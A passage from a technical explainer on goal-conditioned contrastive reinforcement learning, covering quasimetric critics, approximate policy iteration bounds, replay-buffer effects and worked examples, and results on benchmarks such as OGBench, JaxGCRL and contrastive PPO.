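This refutes the claim that Monte Carlo critics can never stitch, but it is weaker evidence about fixed datasets, such as those of *OGBench*, where contrastive reinforcement learning only partly succeeded at stitching. The agents in the box tasks collected 500 million transitions during training with their own policies. As the agents improved, even a Monte Carlo critic was therefore evaluating a long series of improved policies. The agents may also have practised rearranging all the boxes, which the training task did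 not require, because the rules as described do not stop an exploring agent from moving a box that starts in place.

### Critics that obey the triangle inequality

A network can also have a rule about routes built into it. A quasimetric, the kind of distance that QRL learned in the *OGBench* comparison, always obeys the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

but may differ between the way there and the way back, as it does on a hill. One common design turns states into vectors x and y and computes

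d(x, y) = max_i max(0, x_i − y_i) + ‖x − y‖

Only the first part depends on direction. Both parts obey the triangle inequality, so the network's distances do too, whatever its weights.

QRL limits the distance across each recorded move to one step and then makes other distances as large as these limits allow. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains that the limits on single moves also limit the distance between the ends of any path made of such moves. The distances can therefore reflect a route that no single recording covers, without any bootstrapping. This assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. If a move succeeds only by chance, one recorded success is enough to make the two states look close.

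A contrastive critic can use the same design, with the distance defined by

Q(s, a, g) = V(g, g) exp(−d((s, a), g))

where V(g, g) is the value of already being at the goal. But Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, point out that the triangle inequality holds for the distances of any policy, including a poor one. In the two-room example, the demonstrator gets from the start to room B with probability 0.5 and from B to the goal with probability 0.2. The product, 0.1, is below the 0.35 for the whole trip, so the demonstrator's values already obey the rule, and enforcing it changes nothing.

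Their method, temporal metric distillation (TMD), adds two constraints. One makes the distance after an action agree with the distances from the states it leads to:

exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ E[ exp(−d(s′, g)) ]

The other sets the distance from a state to each action available in it to zero, d(s, (s, a)) = 0. By the triangle inequality, this gives

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g) = d((s, a), g)

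for every action a. A state is therefore at least as close to the goal as its best action makes it, however rarely the demonstrator took that action. In room B, x leads straight to the goal, so B's value rises to 1, and the constraint on single moves passes this on to going right at the start. Myers and colleagues prove that the distances converge to the optimal ones if the data cover every state and action. Without full coverage, an unrecorded action with a mistakenly short distance also pulls its state too close to the goal.

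The table gives success rates in percent on four *OGBench* stitching datasets. CMD is a contrastive method with a quasimetric but without the two extra constraints.

| Maze | Contrastive | CMD | TMD | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium | 36.2 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 18.0 |
| Humanoid, large | 4.0 | 9.3 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| Ant, large | 10.8 | 29.0 | 37.3 | 18.4 |
| Point, with teleporters | 4.1 | 15.7 | 29.3 | 8.6 |

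CMD did better than ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning on all four, although in theory it still estimates the demonstrator's distances. Broken-off recordings may explain this. In the earlier example, where one recording ran from A to W and another from W to G, the recorded frequencies imply an infinite distance from A to G but finite distances from A to W and from W to G, which violates the triangle inequality. A quasimetric network always satisfies that inequality, so it has to assign the trip from A to G a finite distance. CMD also uses a different contrastive loss, which may account for some of the improvement. On the teleporter maze, plain goal-conditioned imitation scored 31.5, slightly more than TMD.

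*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) keeps the quasimetric but takes longer steps through the data. Its method, MQE, picks a waypoint w that the recorded trajectory reached k steps after (s, a) and trains exp(−d((s, a), g)) towards γ^k exp(−d(w, g)), for goals g from anywhere in the batch. In a giant ant maze with only short recorded trajectories, MQE succeeded 35.1% of the time, while HIQL succeeded 1.8% of the time and contrastive reinforcement learning never did. In a giant humanoid maze, using only single steps reduced MQE's success rate from 26.5% to zero.

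MQE also stitched on a real robot arm. The training data showed the arm moving one object at a time, while a test image showed several objects in new places. With two objects, MQE succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts, compared with 4 for GCIQL and 1 for GCBC. MQE succeeded 4 times with three objects and twice with four, while GCIQL and GCBC never succeeded with either number. MQE's formal guarantee is only that, with finitely many states and full coverage, the new policy is at least as good as the demonstrator.

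On the Few-to-Many box task, the quasimetric method CMD learned more slowly than contrastive reinforcement learning, succeeded less often and lost more performance between training and testing. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that direction-dependent distances are a needless complication there, because every route on the open grid is equally long in both directions. They did not test TMD or MQE.

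### What generalisation cannot correct

Generalisation can help a Monte Carlo critic when the recordings contain no route from a state to a goal. In the example with A, W and G, a critic that fitted the data perfectly would rule out the trip from A to G. But in a large state space almost no pair occurs twice, and the critic has to compute every score as φ(s, a)·ψ(g). If W and G tend to follow the same actions elsewhere in the data, ψ(W) and ψ(G) will be similar, and an action that leads to W will also score well for G.

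Generalisation does not help where the recordings contain enough data to estimate a value well, but that value reflects the demonstrator's mistakes. In the two-room example, going right led to the goal on 20% of recorded trips. A larger network with more data would estimate that figure more precisely, and the actor would go left with more confidence. Raising the estimated value of going right to 1 requires a training target based on better choices in room B, such as the actor's own next action in C-learning or the best available action in TMD.

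The network's estimate for a route that nobody recorded may be wrong. For example, two places on opposite sides of a thin wall have nearly the same coordinates, and a critic that treats them alike will send the agent into the wall. Estimates also tend to get worse with distance, and on the stitching data contrastive reinforcement learning did much worse in the large ant maze than in the medium one.

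## Whether collecting new data makes the loop approximate policy iteration

A learner that can act in the environment doesn't have to work out the new actor's futures from old recordings. It can run the actor and see what happens. Online contrastive reinforcement learning repeats the following steps:

1. The current actor pursues a series of commanded goals, and the learner stores the trajectories in a replay buffer, a large store of past experience.
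2. The learner trains the critic on state-action pairs and later states from the buffer.
3. It trains the actor to prefer the actions that the critic scores highly.
4. The updated actor collects more trajectories.

Repeating the procedure on new data would be policy iteration with small errors if the critic were accurate for the latest actor in every round. Eysenbach and colleagues write that this repetition "corresponds to approximate policy improvement". They base this on Lemma 4.2, their guarantee for a single step, and on a lemma from *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis.

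### The Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis bound

The textbook limits how far approximate policy iteration can end up from the optimum. Let δ be the evaluation error, the largest difference in any state between the estimated and true values of the current policy. Let ε be the improvement error, the most that the new policy's choice of action can fall short of the best choice according to the estimated values. (This ε has nothing to do with the filter's threshold.) If these limits hold in every round, then after many rounds the loss in any state, compared with the optimal policy, is at most

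(ε + 2γδ) / (1 − γ)²

as *Operator Splitting Value Iteration* (2022) restates it.

The bound extends the argument used earlier for a single step. With both kinds of error, one decision can lose η = ε + 2γδ, which adds up to η/(1 − γ) over all time steps. An exact step would have multiplied the largest gap to the optimum by at most γ, so

new gap ≤ γ × old gap + η/(1 − γ)

Over repeated rounds, the losses add up, but each loss is multiplied by γ in every later round. The sum approaches η/(1 − γ)².

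With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and no improvement error, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 198. Goal-reaching returns are at most 1, so the bound is vacuous. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, δ would have to be about 0.000005 in every state and every round.

The bound also allows the policies to keep changing forever. Suppose two routes succeed with probabilities 0.50 and 0.55, and a critic trained only on the latest trips always gives the unused route a value of 0.60. The actor then switches routes in every round, though its success probability is never more than 0.05 below that of the better route. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes approximate policy iteration as stable but not convergent.

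If the policies converge, the bound improves to 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 1.98 in the example above and still vacuous. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) reports that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis found convergence quite uncommon unless the errors were extremely small. In practice the bounds are often too pessimistic, and *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a few rounds often produce most of the eventual gain.

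### What the practical loop changes

The bound holds for any method whose errors stay within δ and ε, so using it for contrastive reinforcement learning requires knowing how large that method's errors can become.

Some of the error comes from stopping evaluation early. The critic gets only a limited number of gradient updates before the actor changes again, so it is always somewhat out of date.

The replay buffer holds trajectories from many earlier actors, so the critic learns a mixture of their futures. Although Eysenbach and colleagues call the method on-policy, they reuse each transition as often as standard off-policy algorithms do. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues classify the same method as off-policy in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026). Training from a replay buffer is still common, as in *Hyperspherical Contrastive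 Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* and *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, both from October 2026.

Pooling commanded goals can cause an error that no amount of new data removes. In the delivery-robot example, a greedy actor takes the lift to room g1, which succeeds 60% of the time, and uses the junction only for trips to g2. Suppose it now takes a random action 10% of the time, choosing equally between the two options. It then goes to the junction on 5% of its trips to g1 and 95% of its trips to g2, and turns the way it intended 95% of the time. The share of all junction trips that end in g1 is

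0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

The critic therefore gives the junction a value of 0.095 for reaching g1, below the lift's 0.6, although the junction's true value for an actor pursuing g1 is 0.95. The loop converges to the wrong action even with unlimited fresh data and some exploration.

Lemma 4.2 does not rule this out, because its bound holds only for a collector that behaves almost identically under every command. An actor that gets better at reaching different goals must vary its behavior more between commands, so a successful loop would soon violate this condition even if the first collector met it. The practical method also leaves out the filter.

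Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, explains a further difficulty with neural networks. Training usually controls the average error over the data, but the Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis bound needs a limit on the largest error. Suppose 5% of the trips in the data enter a certain room, and the critic's value for that room is wrong by 0.5. This adds only 0.025 to the average error per trip, but a policy that always goes to that room is exposed to the full error of 0.5 on every trip.

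Bounds based on average errors therefore include a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often a policy could visit some states than they appear in the training data. It is at least 20 in this example, and can be infinite. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) requires the training distribution to give every state some weight even when there are no errors. Matching exact policy iteration thus requires exploration, which more gradient updates can't replace.

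### The two rooms with new data

The two-room example shows how old data and a lack of exploration combine. Going left leads to room A and succeeds half the time. Going right leads to room B, where action x always succeeds but the demonstrator usually picked y, which always fails. After one improvement step, the actor picks x in B but still goes left at the start, because the value of going right is still only 0.2.

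If this actor collects data greedily, it never enters B. Every new trajectory goes left, so the estimate for going right stays at 0.2 and the success rate stays at 0.5. If the learner throws away the demonstrations, the critic has no data about going right and must extrapolate. The actor soon corrects an overestimate by going right and seeing the result, but it may never correct an underestimate. Offline, however, overestimates are the greater danger.

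Now let the collector take a random action 10% of the time. It goes right on 5% of trips and then picks x with probability 0.95. Suppose the learner keeps all its data and has collected m new episodes for every demonstration. Per demonstration, the buffer contains 0.5 old trips to the right, of which 0.1 succeeded, and 0.05m new ones, of which 0.0475m succeeded. The critic's value for going right is therefore

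(0.1 + 0.0475m) / (0.5 + 0.05m)

This exceeds the 0.5 for going left when

0.0475m − 0.025m > 0.25 − 0.1, or m > 0.15/0.0225 ≈ 6.7

| New episodes per demonstration | Estimated value of going right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 6.7 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.70 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, the actor needs about 6,700 new episodes before it changes direction. By then it has entered B more than 330 times and reached the goal on 95% of those visits. Training on the new data alone would assign a value of 0.95 to going right and correct the ranking immediately, provided the data included enough visits to B.

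The delay depends on how much the collector explores. With 1% random actions, the learner needs about 61 new episodes per demonstration, and with 50% it needs 2.4. But if every action is random, the new visits to B succeed only half the time and going right never overtakes going left.

A Monte Carlo critic's values include the effects of exploratory mistakes. Suppose B required a series of correct actions, each taken with probability 0.95, and any mistake ended the trip. With 13 actions, B would be worth 0.513 and the actor would still learn to go right. With 14, B would be worth 0.488 and the actor would learn to go left, even though it could follow the route through B perfectly once it stopped exploring. Reducing exploration over time can help, but only if the learner also reduces the influence of the earlier, more random data.

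### Discarding old data

A replay buffer with limited space eventually solves the problem of the old demonstrations. In the example with 10% random actions, going right overtakes going left once the demonstrations make up less than about 13% of the buffer. A smaller buffer reaches that point sooner but also discards useful experience sooner.

Osman and colleagues' method, contrastive proximal policy optimisation (CPPO), removes the buffer. It collects a batch of trajectories with the current actor in many copies of the environment, trains the critic and the actor for several passes over that batch, and then collects another. CPPO also commands the same goal every time, so it avoids the mixing of commands that caused the delivery robot's failure.

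For each action taken, CPPO calculates how far its critic score exceeds the average score of the current policy's actions:

A(s, a, g) = f(s, a, g) − E_π[ f(s, a′, g) ]

It then makes actions with a positive difference more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the change in each action's probability removes the incentive to move far from the collecting policy.

If the critic is exact, f equals log Q plus a term that does not depend on the action. A small step that changes each action's probability in proportion to π(a)A(s, a, g) then changes the average Q-value in proportion to the covariance of Q and log Q. This covariance is never negative, because log Q increases with Q, so the step meets the condition of the policy-improvement theorem. A neural network's update only approximates this step, because it uses a limited batch and changes the policy in many states at once.

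CPPO's drawback is that it needs more new data. If only 5% of trips enter B, a batch of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no visits to B, and a learner without a buffer can't reuse earlier ones. In experiments, CPPO beat earlier contrastive methods on 14 of 18 tasks but did worse on continuous control with a single agent, so using fresh data isn't always better than reusing old experience.

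### Correcting old data with TD learning

C-learning can evaluate the current actor using the old data. It therefore corrects the value of going right in the two-room example and the value of the delivery robot's junction without collecting new episodes.

A theorem in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the advantage of repeated TD updates. It applies to a smaller problem in which the learner knows the outcomes of actions in a set of states and uses the old policy's values wherever the agent leaves that set. The best policy for this problem has values at least as high as those from taking one greedy action and then returning to the old policy. A replay buffer can serve as an approximate model of such a set, and repeated TD updates can approximate the solution.

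Besides the bootstrapping problems described earlier, TD learning cannot make up for missing experience. If no trajectory had ever entered B, the learner would still need to explore. In online experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues found that a version trained on both recorded futures and TD targets was consistently among their best.

### Conservative policy iteration

Another remedy is to change the policy more slowly. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes the old policy with a greedy one:

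new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy

*Safe Policy Iteration* explains the reason for such small updates. A policy's Q-values predict another policy's performance well if the two visit similar states, as similar policies tend to do.

A conservative update also keeps some of the old policy's variety. Suppose the learner in the two-room example starts from the demonstrator's policy, uses α = 0.1, evaluates each new policy exactly from fresh data, and adds no random actions.

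| Steps taken | Probability of going right | Probability of x in room B | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At first the policy goes right less often, because B still has a low value. But the policy keeps visiting B while it learns to pick x there. After five steps, B's value is 0.53, higher than room A's, and the policy starts to go right more often. A full greedy step would have ended the visits to B before the critic could estimate its new value.

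Kakade and Langford's method chooses α from an estimate of the gain that a greedy policy offers. Scherrer gives the rule as

α = (1 − γ)(Â − ρ/3) / (4γV_max)

where Â is the estimated average advantage of the greedy policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits. V_max is the largest possible value, and ρ is the tolerance. The algorithm stops when Â is no more than 2ρ/3. Until then, the policy's average value from the chosen distribution of starting states rises in every round. This is a stronger promise than the Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis bound makes, since that bound allows the policy to get worse between rounds.

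However, the steps are extremely small. In the two-room example with γ = 0.99, the rule gives an initial α of about 0.00001, so the change that took five steps in the table would take tens of thousands. For the general case, Scherrer shows that the algorithm stops after at most 72γV_max²/ρ² rounds. With values between 0 and 1, perfect greedy choices and the most favourable starting distribution, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires ρ = 0.00001, which puts the limit at about 7 × 10¹¹ rounds.

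Ordinary approximate policy iteration gets close to its own bound in about 1,150 rounds with an error tolerance of the same size, but that bound contains a different concentrability coefficient, which can be infinite. The coefficient for conservative policy iteration compares the starting distribution only with the states that an optimal policy visits, so a user who knows roughly which states a good policy visits can keep this coefficient small.

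Scherrer notes that a fixed α such as 0.1 works well in practice, although the guarantee of steady improvement no longer applies. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* shows that a smaller α reduces oscillation but needs about 1/α times as many steps. Therefore, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, reducing the largest gap tenfold can take about 2,300 steps instead of the 230 calculated earlier for full steps.

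*Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) describes a related approach that penalises the KL divergence from the previous policy. Unlike the offline cloning term, this penalty lets the actor move further from the demonstrator over time, because the reference policy is updated along with the actor.

Small steps do not correct a biased critic, though. If the learner kept all the demonstrations, B's value would rise more slowly than in the table, and the policy might almost stop visiting B before that value passed 0.5. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) combines mixed policies with value estimates that never exceed the current policy's true Q-values. Such estimates prevent false gains, but a contrastive critic doesn't provide them automatically.

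### What happens when imitation runs in a loop

Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning becomes goal-conditioned supervised learning when the agent also collects new data after each update. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses a general version in which the command contains a goal g and the number of time steps h left to reach it.

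If every action has only one possible outcome, a single update is enough to make the policy optimal. Suppose a recorded segment starts in state s with action a and ends at g after h steps. Taking a and repeating the rest of the segment will always reach g in h steps, so every action that the learner imitates in s for the command "reach g in h steps" is optimal. The proof assumes that the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability, and it covers the achievable commands that the agent can encounter.

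The time limit in the command affects which trips an imitator learns from. In the earlier example, the demonstrator completed a 50-move route every time but a 5-move route only 20% of the time, and a greedy contrastive actor chose the long route. An imitator commanded to arrive in exactly five moves learns only from successful trips along the short route.

This argument fails when outcomes depend on chance, because a segment may have succeeded through luck. Repeated imitation can then make a policy worse, as in the example of the machine with two buttons. The agent's goal is a blue ball in 90% of trials, for which button 1 is better, and an orange ball in the rest, for which button 2 is better. Suppose button 2 produces a blue ball whenever it doesn't produce an orange one, and the agent starts by pressing the better button for each goal. After every update, the agent collects unlimited new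 data.

| Updates | Probability of pressing button 2 for orange | Success for orange |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Most orange balls in the data come from button 1, because the agent presses it so often when the goal is blue. Imitating those presses makes button 1 even more common, and the success rate for orange approaches 0.5. A greedy contrastive actor with an exact critic would still press button 2 when the goal is orange.

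Štrupl and colleagues show that repeated imitation can also be unstable. In some environments with random outcomes, an arbitrarily small change in the outcome probabilities can make the learned policy's success rate jump. But when the environment is nearly deterministic, the success rate stays close to optimal after any finite number of updates. The policy can still jump in that case, because a small change in the probabilities may alter which of several equally good actions is most likely.

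For infinitely many updates, they prove similar results in two special cases: when episodes can start from all the relevant combinations of state and command, and when each such combination has only one optimal action.

### Learning only from commands that succeeded

Convergence becomes much easier if the learner keeps only the segments that reached the commanded goal at the commanded time. Repeated imitation then turns into reward-weighted regression, whose update is

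π_{n+1}(a | s, h, g) ∝ π_n(a | s, h, g) × Q^{π_n}(s, a, h, g)

Here the Q-value is the probability of carrying out the command. Štrupl and colleagues cite a proof that this procedure converges to an optimal policy given exact updates and unlimited data, even when outcomes are random. In the button example, the learner would imitate a press that produced an orange ball only if it had been told to produce one, so it would keep pressing button 2.

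Reward-weighted regression also solves the two-room problem. If reaching the goal is the only command, its first four updates raise the success rate from 0.35 to 0.64, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.88. The first update lowers the probability of going right to 0.29. New trips then show that x always succeeds, and the odds of going right double with every later update.

The drawback is that the learner discards every segment that ended somewhere other than the commanded goal. Relabelling is used mainly to learn from these segments, and early in training they may be nearly all the data.

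A replay buffer that favours successful episodes can have a similar effect. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which every return is 0 or 1 and the learner uses only segments that run to the end of an episode. The buffer gradually fills with episodes that both aimed for success and achieved it, which turns the method into reward-weighted regression. But when high returns depend on luck, favouring them may lead the agent to keep attempting a risky route with a rare large reward and ignore a safer one that has a higher average return.

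They also study a version that mixes each updated policy with random actions, as practical methods often do to keep exploring. They prove that this version behaves near-optimally in nearly deterministic environments, apart from the loss due to the random actions, and the proof does not require the two special conditions. With two actions, one of them optimal, and a 10% random component, the probability of choosing the optimal action approaches 0.95 as the environment approaches a deterministic one.

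For four actions, a horizon of ten steps and the same 10% random component, the explicit error bound applies only if the transition probabilities differ from deterministic ones by less than about 10⁻¹⁸. The result explains why nearly deterministic environments are favourable, but the bound is too restrictive to give a useful error estimate for a typical robot task. The analysis also assumes finitely many states, unlimited data, no replay buffer and no neural network.

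### Newer convergence results

Recent proofs cover parts of the contrastive loop. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues proved an improvement guarantee that holds within a model built from a fixed dataset. The guarantee therefore does not cover an actor that changes its own training data by exploring.

Oren and colleagues prove convergence for a new policy update that moves less towards an action when its estimated advantage is unreliable. They model the errors as random noise with an average of zero, but old or pooled data can produce a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In the two-room example, a million demonstrations would give a precise estimate of 0.2 for the value of going right, and the update would treat that estimate as reliable.

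The closest result to a convergence proof for the full loop is still the 2020 C-learning result, which assumes finitely many states and actions and uses TD targets instead of recorded futures. No published proof appears to cover the usual combination of a Monte Carlo critic, a replay buffer, several commanded goals and neural networks. The delivery-robot example rules out a general proof that this combination reaches the optimal policy, because the loop in that example settles on the wrong action even with exact frequencies and continued exploration.

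## What online contrastive reinforcement learning has achieved

Published experiments mostly measure improvement by whether an online learner's success at test goals rises. A few also track whether that success lasts, but none compares the final policy with a known optimum. A learner can keep improving without ever settling on one policy, and even if it does settle, that policy may be far from the best.

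Success can rise even if the loop needed only one improvement step, because more data also make the critic more accurate. One exact step from random behaviour can already be optimal, as it was for the random walker. Skills that depend on data only an improved policy could have collected are better evidence that the loop needed more than one step.

### From bin picking to JaxGCRL

In online experiments in 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues compared methods on a task where a simulated robot arm had to lift an object out of one bin and put it in another. Only contrastive reinforcement learning solved the task from state observations.

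Bortkiewicz and colleagues then made such experiments up to 22 times faster than with the original code by running the simulator, the replay buffer and the training on a single graphics processor. Ten million time steps take about ten minutes. Their benchmark, JaxGCRL, has eight tasks, in which simulated robots walk to a place, get through mazes or push objects.

They compared contrastive reinforcement learning with PPO and with two TD methods, SAC and TD3, each with and without goal relabelling. These methods received a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere. After 50 million time steps, contrastive reinforcement learning had the highest success rate on most of the eight tasks and was the only method to learn something on all of them. Its success rate on the hardest tasks was still low.

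More experience did not always fix this. With larger networks and 300 million time steps, success stayed at around 40% in a large ant maze and in a task where the ant pushes a ball. More gradient updates per time step clearly helped only on a task where an arm pushes an object. On other tasks they made no difference or hurt performance. This suggests that unfinished critic training was not the main source of error, but the actor received extra updates too, so the test does not isolate the critic.

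### Deeper networks

Making the networks deeper produced much larger gains. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) increased the actor and both critic networks from the usual 4 layers to 64. To keep training stable, they normalised the activity in each layer and added the input of every four-layer block to its output, so that information isn't lost as it passes through many layers.

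Each agent's score is the number of time steps it spent near the goal in a 1,000-step episode. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object, easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

All ten scores rose, by factors from 1.8 to about 1,000, though the largest factors come from scores that started near zero. The deep version beat every other method on eight tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first and the deep version only caught up. Training the humanoid on open ground took 11 hours instead of 1.5.

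Performance often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid with 4-layer networks fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16-layer networks walked there upright. In a U-shaped maze, a humanoid with 256-layer networks learned to vault over the wall. Performance in this maze kept improving with depth up to 1,024 layers in the critic, but the actor had to stay at 512 because the loss of a deeper actor exploded early in training.

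Deeper networks could help by representing values better or by collecting better data. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by having one agent, the collector, fill a replay buffer from which a deep and a shallow network learned without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Extra capacity therefore helped only when the data covered enough of the environment, and in this test such data came from a collector that was itself improving.

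Deeper networks did not generally help when training on fixed datasets. Going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered the success of offline contrastive reinforcement learning on two of three OGBench datasets and raised it slightly on the third, a stitching dataset from the medium ant maze. Making only the critic deeper did not help either. Depth did improve goal-conditioned imitation on the stitching dataset, so deep networks can learn from fixed data. The difference may come from the actor exploiting the critic's errors, which imitation avoids.

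In one online test, deeper networks also combined short trips into longer ones. Starts and goals were at most 3 units apart in training, while the test goals were farther away, on the other side of a wall. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, and networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest. As in the box-moving study, larger networks made Monte Carlo critics better at this kind of stitching.

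### Exploration before the first success

The loop can continue only if the actor keeps reaching states where it can learn something new. In the two-room example, a greedy actor never returned to the better room, and its success rate stayed at 0.5.

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, tested exploration by having an agent pursue one difficult goal from the start of training, without rewards, demonstrations or easier intermediate goals. In a bin-picking task, the goal was a single observation of a block in the left bin. The agent first learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to pick it up, and finally to carry it across. The early skills appeared long before the agent first reached the goal, and it explored less once it could do so reliably.

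This is some of the best evidence that the loop continues past its first step. Random movements would hardly ever lift a block and carry it to another bin, so the data for the last skill had to come from a policy that had already learned the earlier ones.

But policy iteration does not explain how the agent first reached the goal. Before the first success, no recorded future contains the goal, so a critic that only counted recorded futures would give every action a value of zero. An improvement step would then have no basis for preferring one action over another. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach write that they lack a clear theoretical understanding of why the method explores so well.

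Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-Conditioned RL*. They argue that the agent maximises an implicit reward that comes from the critic's own representations. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* adapts one of their lemmas, which shows where this reward comes from. Suppose that all the critic's vectors have length one and that training spreads them evenly over a sphere with many dimensions. The average vector of the states that follow s and a then points in roughly the same direction as φ(s, a):

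E[ψ(s⁺)] ≈ ρ φ(s, a)

Here s⁺ is a future state with a geometric look-ahead time, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. Taking the inner product with ψ(g) gives

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g) ≈ (1/ρ) E[ψ(s⁺)·ψ(g)]

The right-hand side is proportional to a Q-value whose reward is the similarity between the next state's vector and the goal's. An actor that maximises f therefore heads for states that the network represents as similar to the goal, even if no trajectory has reached the goal from those states.

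According to Bastankhah and colleagues, these similarities change during training so that they encourage exploration until the agent finds the goal and returning to it afterwards. They attribute the effect to low-rank representations, which describe many states with relatively few numbers, rather than to neural networks as such. Early progress therefore depends on the critic's approximation, which counts as error in the theory of policy iteration.

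Following the similarities is not guaranteed to lead to the goal. In the hyperspherical study, standard contrastive reinforcement learning had some success in two ant mazes with the goal fixed at the most distant place in each, while three of the other four existing methods had none. But it fell far behind a method that plans intermediate goals when the task was to build towers of several cubes.

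### Contrastive PPO

CPPO, Osman and colleagues' method without a replay buffer, comes closest to the loop that the theory describes. In each round, 512 copies of the environment run for 128 time steps each, giving 65,536 new time steps. A full run has 1,250 rounds.

For each recorded action, the actor maximises

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the action's advantage according to the critic, and r is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps r within the given limits, and ε is 0.2 in the tasks with discrete actions. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain in that round. CPPO therefore takes many small improvement steps instead of a few greedy ones.

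The critic is still approximate even with fresh data. In the discrete tasks, it trains on each batch only once and otherwise relies on what it learned from earlier actors. The short trajectories also cut off more than a quarter of the look-ahead times at γ = 0.99.

Osman and colleagues trained every method ten times on each of 18 tasks, for 80 million time steps. The table compares CPPO with earlier contrastive methods that use a replay buffer.

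| Tasks | Agents | Actions | CPPO | Replay-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navix grid worlds (4) | one | discrete | 0.995 | 0.702 |
| SMAX battles (6) | several | discrete | 0.956 | 0.840 |
| Connector path-laying (4) | several | discrete | 0.955 | 0.909 |
| JaxNav wheeled robots (1) | several | continuous | 0.692 | 0.626 |
| JaxGCRL arm and ant (3) | one | continuous | 0.806 | 0.916 |

These scores can be used to rank the methods, but they are not success rates, because Osman and colleagues rescale the results before averaging them. A score of 0.955 on Connector does not mean the agents won 95.5% of the time. On the largest Connector grid, with 23 agents, CPPO won only 10.7% of the time.

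CPPO and the replay-based methods differ in their underlying algorithms as well as in the age of their data. The replay-based methods are built on SAC or deep Q-networks, and SAC has to approximate discrete actions with continuous ones. Osman and colleagues suspect that such workarounds weaken these methods on discrete tasks, so CPPO's lead on those tasks may not come from fresh data.

The tasks also differ from the theory's setting. In 11 of the 18, several agents learn at once, so each agent's environment keeps changing, whereas the policy-improvement theorem assumes a fixed environment. In Navix, the agent sees only a small part of the grid. The three JaxGCRL tasks fit the theory best because they have one agent that sees the full state, and the replay-based method did better on them.

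Osman and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this failure but give no evidence for either. With continuous actions, CPPO has to estimate the average score from a sample of actions, which adds noise. SAC also generally beats PPO on continuous control, regardless of the critic. The short batches may also matter, since a walk through a maze can take longer than 128 time steps. Mixed commands may contribute too, because CPPO was designed for a single fixed goal, but the JaxGCRL tasks draw a new goal position for each episode, so its critic still pools behaviour aimed at different places.

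CPPO also did well against ordinary PPO with hand-written rewards, matching or beating it on 12 of the 18 tasks. It matched PPO on Navix and SMAX and beat it on Connector, but PPO was better on the continuous tasks. On Connector, the difference grew with the size of the problem:

| Connector grid | Agents | CPPO wins | PPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3 | about 91% | about 91% |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 46.2% | 39.3% |
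| 15 × 15 | 23 | 10.7% | 0.6% |

PPO must pass values back through more time steps on larger grids. Osman and colleagues suggest that errors build up as it does so, and that a contrastive critic avoids this problem.

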